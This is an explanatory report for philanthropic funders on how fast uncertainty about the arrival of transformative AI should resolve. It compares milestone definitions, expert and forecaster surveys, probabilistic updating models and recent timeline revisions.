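# How fast uncertainty about the arrival of transformative AI resolves, and when funders should move money

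## What are funders uncertain about, and which decisions depend on it?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive. The date matters to foundations and large donors that divide their money between AI and other causes, such as health or education in poor countries, because the value of many grants depends on how long the world stays roughly as it is. A scholarship produces benefits over a working life of about forty years. A project to test new AI models for dangerous abilities is most useful before someone builds a dangerous model. Some funders could also hold money back for a few years and decide later, when they may know more.

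The term "transformative AI" (TAI) goes back to Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. People who want to measure it have had to choose more specific criteria. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives two common choices, a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive labour. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a lower threshold, which is AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals went wrong. A tenfold speed-up might come long after a doubling, so two forecasts of "TAI" can refer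 to different events.

### Timelines and hazard rates

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached it, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the years by which the forecaster puts that chance at 10% and 90%. The hazard rate is the chance that AI reaches the milestone in a given year if it has not already done so.

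Ord works through Daniel Kokotajlo's timeline for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* and is well known for expecting early dates. In the version Ord used, from earlier in 2026, the most likely single year was 2028 and the median was 2030. The 10th percentile was 2027 and the 90th was after 2050. Ord also gives the chance of arrival in each US presidential term, and the hazard rates can be calculated from those.

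| Presidential term | Chance of arrival in the term | Chance of arrival by its end | Chance in the term if not before | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 28% | about 11% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% | 63% | 49% | about 15% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% | 76% | 35% | about 10% |
| Later or never | 24% | – | – | – |

On this timeline, as of 2026, transformative AI has a 28% chance of arriving before January 2029 and a 35% chance of arriving in the second term, the four years that follow. If it hasn't arrived by January 2029, its chance of arriving in the second term rises to 49% (35/72), or about 15% for each year that begins without it. The annual rate drops after 2033. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, that would be evidence that the obstacles are bigger than they looked.

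A funder who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. A funder who heard only "2030" would not know that the same forecaster, Kokotajlo, put a 10% chance on dates after 2050. He has since moved to earlier dates, but most published timelines have the same shape, with an early peak and a long tail to the right. Ord's own timeline for TAI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

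### What forecasters put dates on

Ord describes the figures in the table as chances of transformative AI, but Kokotajlo gave them for a different milestone, AI that matches top experts. This substitution is easy to make because few of the forecasts funders read are for transformative AI itself.

Six other milestones recur, and they come from three sources. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, estimates dates for the steps towards AI that does AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first step, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasts for the later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's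 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers of a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Forecast | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Grace and colleagues, 2023 |
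| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Grace and colleagues, 2023 |
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | No later than the next milestone, which includes it | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody slows down on purpose | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
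| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as the Institute defines it | AI on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 |

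The first two rows show that a question's wording can change the forecast date by decades. The medians are 69 years apart, although both questions went to the same pool of researchers in the same survey and describe nearly the same event. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

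They do not know why. They asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but only before the question about tasks. Before the question about full automation, they had respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have taken automation to mean that employers actually replace their staff, although they were told for both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues misread the question this way too when they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment.

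The format of the question also mattered. Half the respondents named the year by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and their combined median was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined median was 34 years away. The 2047 estimate combines these two different answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions about tasks and occupations. In that reanalysis, the median expert gives automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 at 1% or less. These figures are all from 2023, so they are now poor evidence of the date, though they still show how much the answers depend on the question.

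Surveys can also use the same term for different targets. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts on "high-level machine intelligence" too, and their median respondent gave even odds for around 2040 to 2050. But they defined it as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. Respondents to the later poll gave the same date for a harder achievement, so comparing the dates alone would wrongly suggest that expert opinion had hardly moved in a decade.

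Each of the AI Futures Project's three milestones covers more kinds of work than the last. An Automated Coder replaces the programmers at an AI company. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and of learning from the results. Only TED-AI extends to the rest of the economy. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) specifies that, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, such a system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time. HLMI is the only one of the four milestones that includes physical work, since "every task" covers jobs such as wiring a house.

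The Institute's version of AGI is also about desk work. Panelists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the date is partly a forecast of opinion. Their median of 2050 assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

Differences in definition probably explain little of the gap between the last two rows. TED-AI requires more skill, since it has to beat top experts, while the Institute's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and widely acknowledged. Those conditions could plausibly add some years, but hardly two decades. The panel also answered half a year earlier, before the evidence that led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts. The rest of the gap is real disagreement about the world. Sarma and colleagues likewise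 report in their review that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, still come to very different dates.

### From capability to a changed world

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of TAI into three stages. The first is capability, when a system with a given ability exists somewhere, most likely inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when that ability is part of widely used products and ways of working. The third is societal transformation, when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics on a large scale. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

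As worded, five of the six milestones in the table belong to the first stage. The sixth, the Institute's AGI, is on the edge of the second because it has to be on the market at a tolerable price. TAI belongs to the third. To estimate a date for TAI from any of these milestones, a funder has to add a lag, and its length is also uncertain. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to respond. Software spreads faster: ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might speed up its own adoption. A defensible range for the lag therefore runs from almost nothing to a generation.

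Funders of different causes care about different stages of AI's arrival. A funder of AI safety needs to know when dangerous models will first exist, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous from that day, whether or not anyone can buy it. A funder of schools cares more about when AI will change the wider economy, since that affects what work and wages will look like when today's pupils are forty. The later stage also matters more for most health funders, though this depends on the programme. Malaria nets protect people within the year and are worth buying on almost any timeline. The case for a vaccine programme that needs fifteen years depends more on the timeline, because AI may have transformed medical research by then.

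One uncertainty can therefore resolve while the other stays open. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the safety funder will know when that milestone was reached. The education funder will know that it came early, but not whether the labour market will take three years or thirty to change. Both funders would learn more from a stall in capabilities, because it would delay everything that follows.

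### Which grants can wait

A single cause can include both grants that lose little by waiting and grants that are time-critical. A donor who wants to help workers displaced by AI can keep most of the cash until displacement shows up in wages and job losses, provided that it unfolds over years. But the systems for paying the money out need funding earlier because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work.

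A time-critical grant can't achieve its purpose if the funder delays. The clearest cases are in safety, where testing for dangerous abilities has to happen before a model is released and requires skilled staff and trusted access to unreleased models. If a funder waits for proof that a dangerous ability exists, the team it pays for will start too late to do that testing.

Other grants are useful only if TAI comes late. Ord's examples are founding a research field, building a movement, completing a PhD and writing a book. He allows about five years for a book to go from plan to influence and gives TAI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book has a four-in-five chance of being in time. On the Kokotajlo figures above, a project that matures in January 2033 has a 37% chance of doing so before AI matches top experts. The two estimates use different milestones and time windows,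 so they aren't directly comparable, but a funder's choice of timeline could halve the value of such a grant. Waiting to learn more also leaves less time for the grant to be useful before TAI arrives. A six-year training programme that starts in 2030 instead of 2027 delivers in 2036 instead of 2033.

Ord thinks that nobody can wait for the uncertainty to resolve, because it very probably won't until transformative AI is arriving. That seems right for the uncertainty as a whole. But a funder deciding on a marginal grant needs only enough evidence to change that one decision, and forecasters do change their minds within months.

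A signpost is an observable quantity that should change a timeline when it moves, such as the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. A trigger is a signpost with a threshold and an action agreed in advance. Lead time is the time between deciding to move money and the money having its effect. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their longer timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They also warn against automatic trip wires, because AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on one benchmark after another without any single milestone dramatically changing policy. A trigger also has to come early enough to allow for the lead time. If a foundation needs three years to wind down a schools programme and build up something else, a signal one year before the transformation is too late.

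## How can one tell how fast uncertainty about a date should shrink?

Forecasters revise their AI timelines within months, but only some of the changes a funder sees reflect learning. Probability theory limits how much a rational forecaster should expect to revise a forecast, and links the size of the revisions to how much uncertainty the evidence removes. How soon a forecaster should expect that evidence depends instead on their model of how TAI arises, and two people who give the same odds today can hold very different models.

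### Predictable changes of mind

If a forecaster puts the chance of TAI by 2035 at 40% but fully expects next year's AI systems to raise it to 50%, they already have the evidence and should give 50% now. In symbols, if pₜ is the forecaster's probability at time t, then E[pₜ₊₁ | p₁, …, pₜ] = pₜ, meaning that the average of the probabilities they might hold next equals the one they hold today. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

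*Beliefs Across Time*, a forecasting lecture by Denain and Steinhardt, explains the rule with a weather example. Someone who puts the chance of rain on Friday at 80% every Monday and 20% every Tuesday can't be right on both days, because it would have to rain on both 80% and 20% of those Fridays. Both days' forecasts can be right if the person says 50% every Monday, then moves to 60% in half of the weeks and 40% in the other half.

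The rule applies to the average change in confidence, and the likely direction of a change is often still easy to predict. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a person who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly become more confident, but only by one point, and the 1% chance of falling by 99 points cancels out that expected gain.

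A forecaster can even expect to become more confident of something they think is unlikely. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a boat is heading down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. A sign further down will show whether there is a waterfall. The passenger's estimate of the risk will probably rise to 10% when they read it, although they will probably live. Someone who thinks that TAI by 2035 needs several more years of heavy investment is in a similar position. Their probability should rise a little each year that investment holds up, and fall a lot if investment collapses.

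The chance of a large increase is also limited. A probability has at most a 1/x chance of ever growing by a factor of x, so a funder who puts 2% on TAI by 2030 should see at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 20%. If they expect to be at 20% after the next couple of model releases, 2% is already too low.

### How much movement a forecaster should expect

To measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, let X be 1 if TAI arrives by the year in question and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecaster at probability p, the variance of X is p(1 − p). It is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. If S is the evidence due next year, the law of total variance states:

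Var(X) = E[Var(X | S)] + Var(E[X | S])

The left side is today's uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty the forecaster expects to have left after seeing the evidence. The second is the variance of their new probability, which equals the expected square of the change.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that transformative AI will arrive by some date, and knows that next year's evidence will move the forecast either to 70%, with probability 0.4, or to 20%, with probability 0.6. The average forecast is still 40%. Today's variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It will be 0.21 if the forecast rises and 0.16 if it falls, which makes 0.18 on average. The expected squared change in the forecast is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, which equals the expected fall in variance. A move from 40% to 70% would be enough to change many grants, but this evidence is expected to remove only a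 quarter of the uncertainty.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that the same equality holds over any number of steps. It defines belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty reduction as the fall in p(1 − p) from the start of the period to the end. For a single step, movement minus reduction is (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁). The average of pₜ₊₁ is pₜ, so this difference averages zero over one step or many. If events will eventually settle a question, a forecaster should therefore expect total movement equal to their initial uncertainty. Someone who starts at 40% should expect total movement of 0.24, however long the answer takes.

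The movement can be spread very unevenly. One of Augenblick and Rabin's examples is a politician who will win an election if he gets through the campaign without a gaffe. Suppose his chance is 50% and the campaign lasts hundreds of days. Each day without a gaffe raises the chance by a fraction of a point. If none comes, the chance reaches 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing. In the other half of cases, a gaffe takes it to zero in one jump. Forecasts of TAI by a fixed year can follow the reverse pattern, falling slightly each month without TAI and jumping to 100% if it arrives, so a forecaster whose probability falls slowly isn't necessarily ignoring the evidence.

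Too much movement is easier to criticise, but a forecast has to move a lot before the criticism holds. By Augenblick and Rabin's numerical estimate, a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most about a 5% chance of total movement above 1.31, whatever kind of evidence comes in. The chance is usually far lower. In their simulation of a long run of equally noisy signals, only 0.2% of cases exceeded 1.31. A swing of 30 points adds 0.09 (0.3 squared), so it would take about fifteen such swings to exceed 1.31. Hardly anyone has published that many revisions of a TAI forecast, so the test can't yet show that an individual forecaster's views move too much.

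Augenblick and Rabin compared movement with uncertainty reduction for more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In prediction markets on sports events, the two measures were close to equal once the researchers had removed trading noise. If TAI forecasters resemble the geopolitical ones, a squared movement of 0.06 would correspond to about 0.05 of uncertainty reduction.

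The excess is probably larger in ordinary months. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most AI news, such as another benchmark score or model release, is weak evidence about the date of TAI. A funder therefore has reason to discount small forecast revisions after such news, and to suspect that forecasters have moved too little when something decisive happens.

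All of this applies to probabilities, but much of it fails for dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however jumpy, can be likely for some rational forecaster, because expected values have no fixed scale. A forecaster can also push a median date back year after year and still be updating correctly. Most timelines have a long right tail, so the mean date is later than the median. Both will equal the true date when TAI arrives. A rational forecaster can't expect the mean to move in either direction, so the median has to move later, on average, to meet it. Funders will learn more by asking for the chance of TAI by a fixed year.

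### Three models of the wait

So far, this report has counted TAI's absence as evidence without any account of how strong that evidence is. Pruss (2023) retells a puzzle about this by the philosopher Alan Hájek. A cable installer will come between 8 am and 4 pm, and morning and afternoon are equally likely. Some time is bound to pass after 8 before the installer comes, and once it has, the afternoon is more likely than the morning. So the customer seems to know in advance that they will come to consider the afternoon more likely.

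Pruss points out that this happens only with continuous updating. At any hour chosen beforehand, the average of the possible updated probabilities equals the original probability. If all arrival times are equally likely, there is a one-in-four chance that the installer has come by 10 am, in which case the probability of an afternoon visit falls to zero. Otherwise it rises to two-thirds, so the average is still one half. Years without TAI likewise shift probability towards later years by arithmetic alone, and the size of the shift depends on the model.

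Suppose a forecaster is sure that the hazard rate is 10% in every year. The median wait is then 6.6 years. After four years without TAI it is still 6.6 years, because the forecaster has learned nothing about the process. The chance of TAI by the end of 2036 falls from 65% to 47% over those four years, but only because four of the ten years have gone. The result is similar when the hazard rate varies a little. Kokotajlo's earlier figures imply hazard rates between 10% and 15% a year until 2037, so a few years without top-expert AI would leave the chance of it arriving in the next few years about the same.

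**A constant, unknown hazard.** Laplace's rule of succession also assumes the same chance every year, but the forecaster doesn't know that chance and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(n + 2). Davidson (2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for Open Philanthropy. He defined artificial general intelligence as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, which gave 64 years without success by the end of 2020 and a chance of 1/66 for 2021.

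By the end of 2026, the count of years without success is 70, and the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. Four more years without success would lower that chance to 1/76, or 1.3%. The change is small because the estimate already includes 70 failures.

Davidson discussed Laplace's rule mainly to improve on it. Before any evidence, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. He replaced the 50% with a starting chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. He based this on comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years.

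With Davidson's central figure and usual settings, the chance after n failures is 1/(300 + n). It falls from 1/370 to 1/374 over the same four years, so a forecaster who expected AGI to be hard learns even less from its absence. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% was relying on a belief about its difficulty that they could have held in 1956. His central estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

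These figures are now out of date because Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close AI had come. He thought this made his chances for the next few years too high, since the systems of 2021 were far from AGI. Today the same omission probably makes them too low. He also knew that a constant chance was unrealistic. When he simulated projects that had to complete several steps in order, the yearly chance started near zero, rose to a peak and then declined slowly. After about five decades, it was within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model, as long as the forecaster didn't know how many steps remained.

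One of his variations matters more for how fast uncertainty should shrink. He counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the computation used for the largest training run, as one attempt, instead of counting each year as one. This raised the central chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% using researcher-years and to 15% using computation. If computation grows tenfold in a year, that year contains about 230 attempts, so the absence of AGI that year is far more informative than its absence in a year of slow growth.

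**An unknown compute threshold.** The third model extends this idea by assuming that TAI arrives when effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, reaches a threshold the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose they think the threshold lies somewhere in the next ten orders of magnitude, with each equally likely, and expect effective compute to grow by one order of magnitude a year to the end of 2030 and by 0.3 a year after that.

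The median threshold is five orders of magnitude away. Growth covers four of them by the end of 2030 and the fifth in another three years and four months, which puts the median date in early 2034. If TAI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, six orders remain, and the new median threshold is three orders away. Growth at the slower rate takes ten years to cover those three, which moves the median date to the end of 2040.

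| Model | Chance in 2027 | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance in 2031 if none before | Median at end of 2026 | Median if none by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known 10% hazard | 10% | 34% | 10% | mid-2033 | mid-2037 |
| Laplace's rule from 1956 | 1.4% | 5% | 1.3% | end of 2097 | end of 2105 |
| Compute threshold | 10% | 40% | 5% | early 2034 | end of 2040 |

The 10% and the ten orders of magnitude are invented to keep the comparison simple. In all three models, the median moves later if TAI doesn't arrive. The distribution of the remaining wait stays equally wide with the known hazard and gets wider with Laplace's rule. It narrows only in the threshold model, and not by much. The 80% interval there shrinks from about 20 years to 16, while the median moves by almost seven years.

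The threshold model also has a period in which waiting is unusually informative. By the end of 2030 the forecaster has tested four of the ten orders of magnitude, but over the next four years they test only 1.2 of the remaining six. Learning is fast only while compute grows fast, and TAI is also most likely to arrive in those years. Its yearly chance of arriving climbs from 10% in 2027 to 14% in 2030 and then drops to 5%.

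The best-known model of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), also written for Open Philanthropy. It forecasts when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies would amount to TAI. Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate the computation needed, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, the comparison with a human brain's computation from birth to age 32 gave the lowest estimate, about 10²⁸ FLOP, and the comparison with all the nervous systems in evolutionary history gave the highest, about 10⁴¹. She put a 10% probability on all six being too low.

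Cotra's distribution was a weighted mixture with a hump in the middle, but she updated on the absence of TAI in the same way. She gave less weight to the low end of the range partly because developers had already trained models with a lot of computation, such as the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and none had been transformative. She also expected computation to grow quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. She estimated about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

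### Finding out which model is right

Davidson weighted his competing models and adjusted the weights for AGI's failure to arrive. The same method shows how slowly such a disagreement resolves. If each row of the table has a weight of one third at the end of 2026 and TAI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the weights become 30% for the known hazard, 43% for Laplace's rule and 27% for the compute threshold. Another ten years without TAI would raise Laplace's rule to 61%, still leaving 39% on the two models that predicted an early arrival.

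The known hazard and the compute threshold are especially hard to tell apart because they give TAI similar chances of arriving by the end of 2030, although their probabilities for 2031 differ by a factor of two. If TAI arrived before 2031, the weight on Laplace's rule would fall to 7%, but a funder would have little use for that information by then.

Weather forecasters can check a model against hundreds of days, but TAI will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues note that TAI forecasters have no resolved forecasts to calibrate on and that nobody has independently validated the most influential models.

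Cotra's model has come closest to being tested, and its growth forecast was too low. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander credits her with correctly expecting AI to improve mainly through more computation, at a fairly steady rate. But effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while she had expected 3.6. Most of the gap came from algorithms, whose efficiency tripled each year instead of rising by about 30%. The actual growth in effective compute is close to the one order of magnitude a year in the example above.

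Cotra had named the horizon length as her biggest uncertainty. This is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to a model has made it better or worse, and she considered everything from one second to several years plausible. She said at the time that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's 2023 update of her model, its estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

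For this reason, a timeline from one model will usually be too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had entered single values for growth rates that she should have treated as uncertain. Her 8% probability of TAI before 2030 assumed that those values were right.

Other objections are still open. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that some new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant before 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such approach has appeared so far. This is only weak evidence against him, since one could still appear in any of the next twenty years.

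Evidence about a model's inputs comes sooner than evidence about its conclusion. In the threshold example, suppose the forecaster learns during 2027 that growth will slow at the end of 2028 instead of the end of 2030, perhaps because companies cut their investment plans. The median moves from early 2034 to the end of 2038. A year without TAI would, by itself, have moved it by about twenty months.

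## How far have forecasts moved, and have they narrowed?

Over the last ten years, most published median forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI have moved earlier, some by decades. The spread around those medians has shrunk much less. Many forecasters still think it could arrive a generation or more from now, and people who have seen the same evidence still disagree, even within one team.

### Surveys of AI researchers

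AI Impacts has the longest series of forecasts. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The table gives the median forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, and for full automation of labour, which concerns every occupation.

| Survey | Researchers who answered | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
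|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median forecast for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys and by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the last two. AI Impacts also widened its sample from two venues to six in 2023, so a different mix of people may account for some of the change.

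Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for full automation moved 28 years later, while the median for HLMI hardly moved. The two milestones are so similar that no discovery about AI could plausibly have delayed one by that much without delaying the other, so most of the shift was probably noise. Funders should therefore be slow to read meaning into a change of ten or twenty years in a date that respondents place a century away.

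The forecasts for HLMI narrowed in calendar years, but not relative to the length of the wait. In 2016 the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061, a gap of 36 years. By 2023 those dates were 2027 and 2047, a gap of 20 years. But both dates were also closer to the year of the survey. The wait for a 50% chance was five times the wait for a 10% chance in 2016 (45 years against 9) and about six times in 2023 (24 against 4). The gap shrank because the whole distribution moved towards the present. A smaller gap still helps a funder with a fifteen-year programme, who cares about calendar years, but it doesn't mean that the researchers had become surer of how AI develops.

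These figures cover only the early half of the distribution. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and combined the curves, so the late dates depend partly on the kind of curve used. The combined figures also hide large differences between groups. Grace reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that Asian researchers in the 2016 survey gave a median forecast of 30 years until HLMI, compared with 74 years for North American researchers.

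AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024 and released the results in 2026, by which time one of the forecasts could be checked. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026.

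### Metaculus and the expert panel

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and revise them at any time. Its best-known AI question is when a developer will first announce a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, the median later moved to 2031, with a 25% chance of an announcement by 2027.

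That is a move of about four decades, three times as far as the researchers' median for HLMI moved between 2016 and 2023. The 25% and 50% dates are also only four years apart. However, forecasters can join or leave the question at any time, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join, so some of the fall may come from new participants rather than changed minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by comparing the same panelists' answers over time. In summer 2025 it asked its panel how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using statistician Nate Silver's scale, and it repeated the question in April and May 2026. Level 7 on the scale is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Level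 9 is closest to the definition of TAI.

| Same respondents both times | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters started lower than the experts and moved twice as far, which halved the gap between the two groups. The experts also agreed more on the most likely outcome, with the share who gave their highest probability to level 8 rising from 38% to 53%.

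Although these averages changed little, many individuals changed their forecasts a lot, in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, after nine months of new evidence, 15% of participants had raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% had lowered it by as much. Experts as a group came to expect slightly more from AI over the same period.

The distribution for 2040 also remains wide. In spring 2026, experts put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, leaving 30% for a technology of the decade or something smaller. The average expert therefore thinks AI in 2040 is about as likely to matter no more than credit cards (30%) as to matter at least as much as agriculture (35%).

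The panel hasn't yet produced a series of AGI forecasts that can be compared over time. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. They were more cautious than the experts about AI's impact, so their slightly earlier date is another sign that the two groups now disagree less.

A funder also needs to know whether the spread comes from each expert's own uncertainty or from disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounted for about half of the variation across all the panel's questions. The law of total variance from the previous section divides the spread into the same two parts. If every expert adopted the panel's average forecast but stayed as unsure as before, about half of the variation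 would remain.

One widely discussed result from the panel is weaker than it looked. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each one, but it first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so people who expected less had no answer that fitted. As a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records, the Institute then corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to pick the rapid scenario as the best match. Funders shouldn't treat that figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

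### The AI Futures Project's changes of mind

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months and publishes its reasons, so it is the easiest team to follow closely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing its scenario. His co-authors' medians were later. The team then moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026.

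| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 more likely than not | 2027 more likely than not |

Kokotajlo's forecast of an Automated Coder in late 2029 meant that he had moved later by about a year or more since April 2025, because the coder has to arrive before an intelligence explosion or at the same time. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had thought very fast progress plausible in 2025, judged that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but included no very large jumps. Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, based this mainly on the length of the programming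 tasks that AI could complete. Anyone who had given real weight to very fast progress that year had reason to move their forecast later, even though AI was improving faster than before.

In April 2026 the team moved its forecasts back toward earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new models had kept up the fast trend in task length, and both forecasters now thought the trend itself was faster. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of tasks he assumed an Automated Coder would need to handle, from those that take a person three years to those that take one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Part of the shift was therefore a new opinion about what the milestone requires, which an outsider can't easily check.

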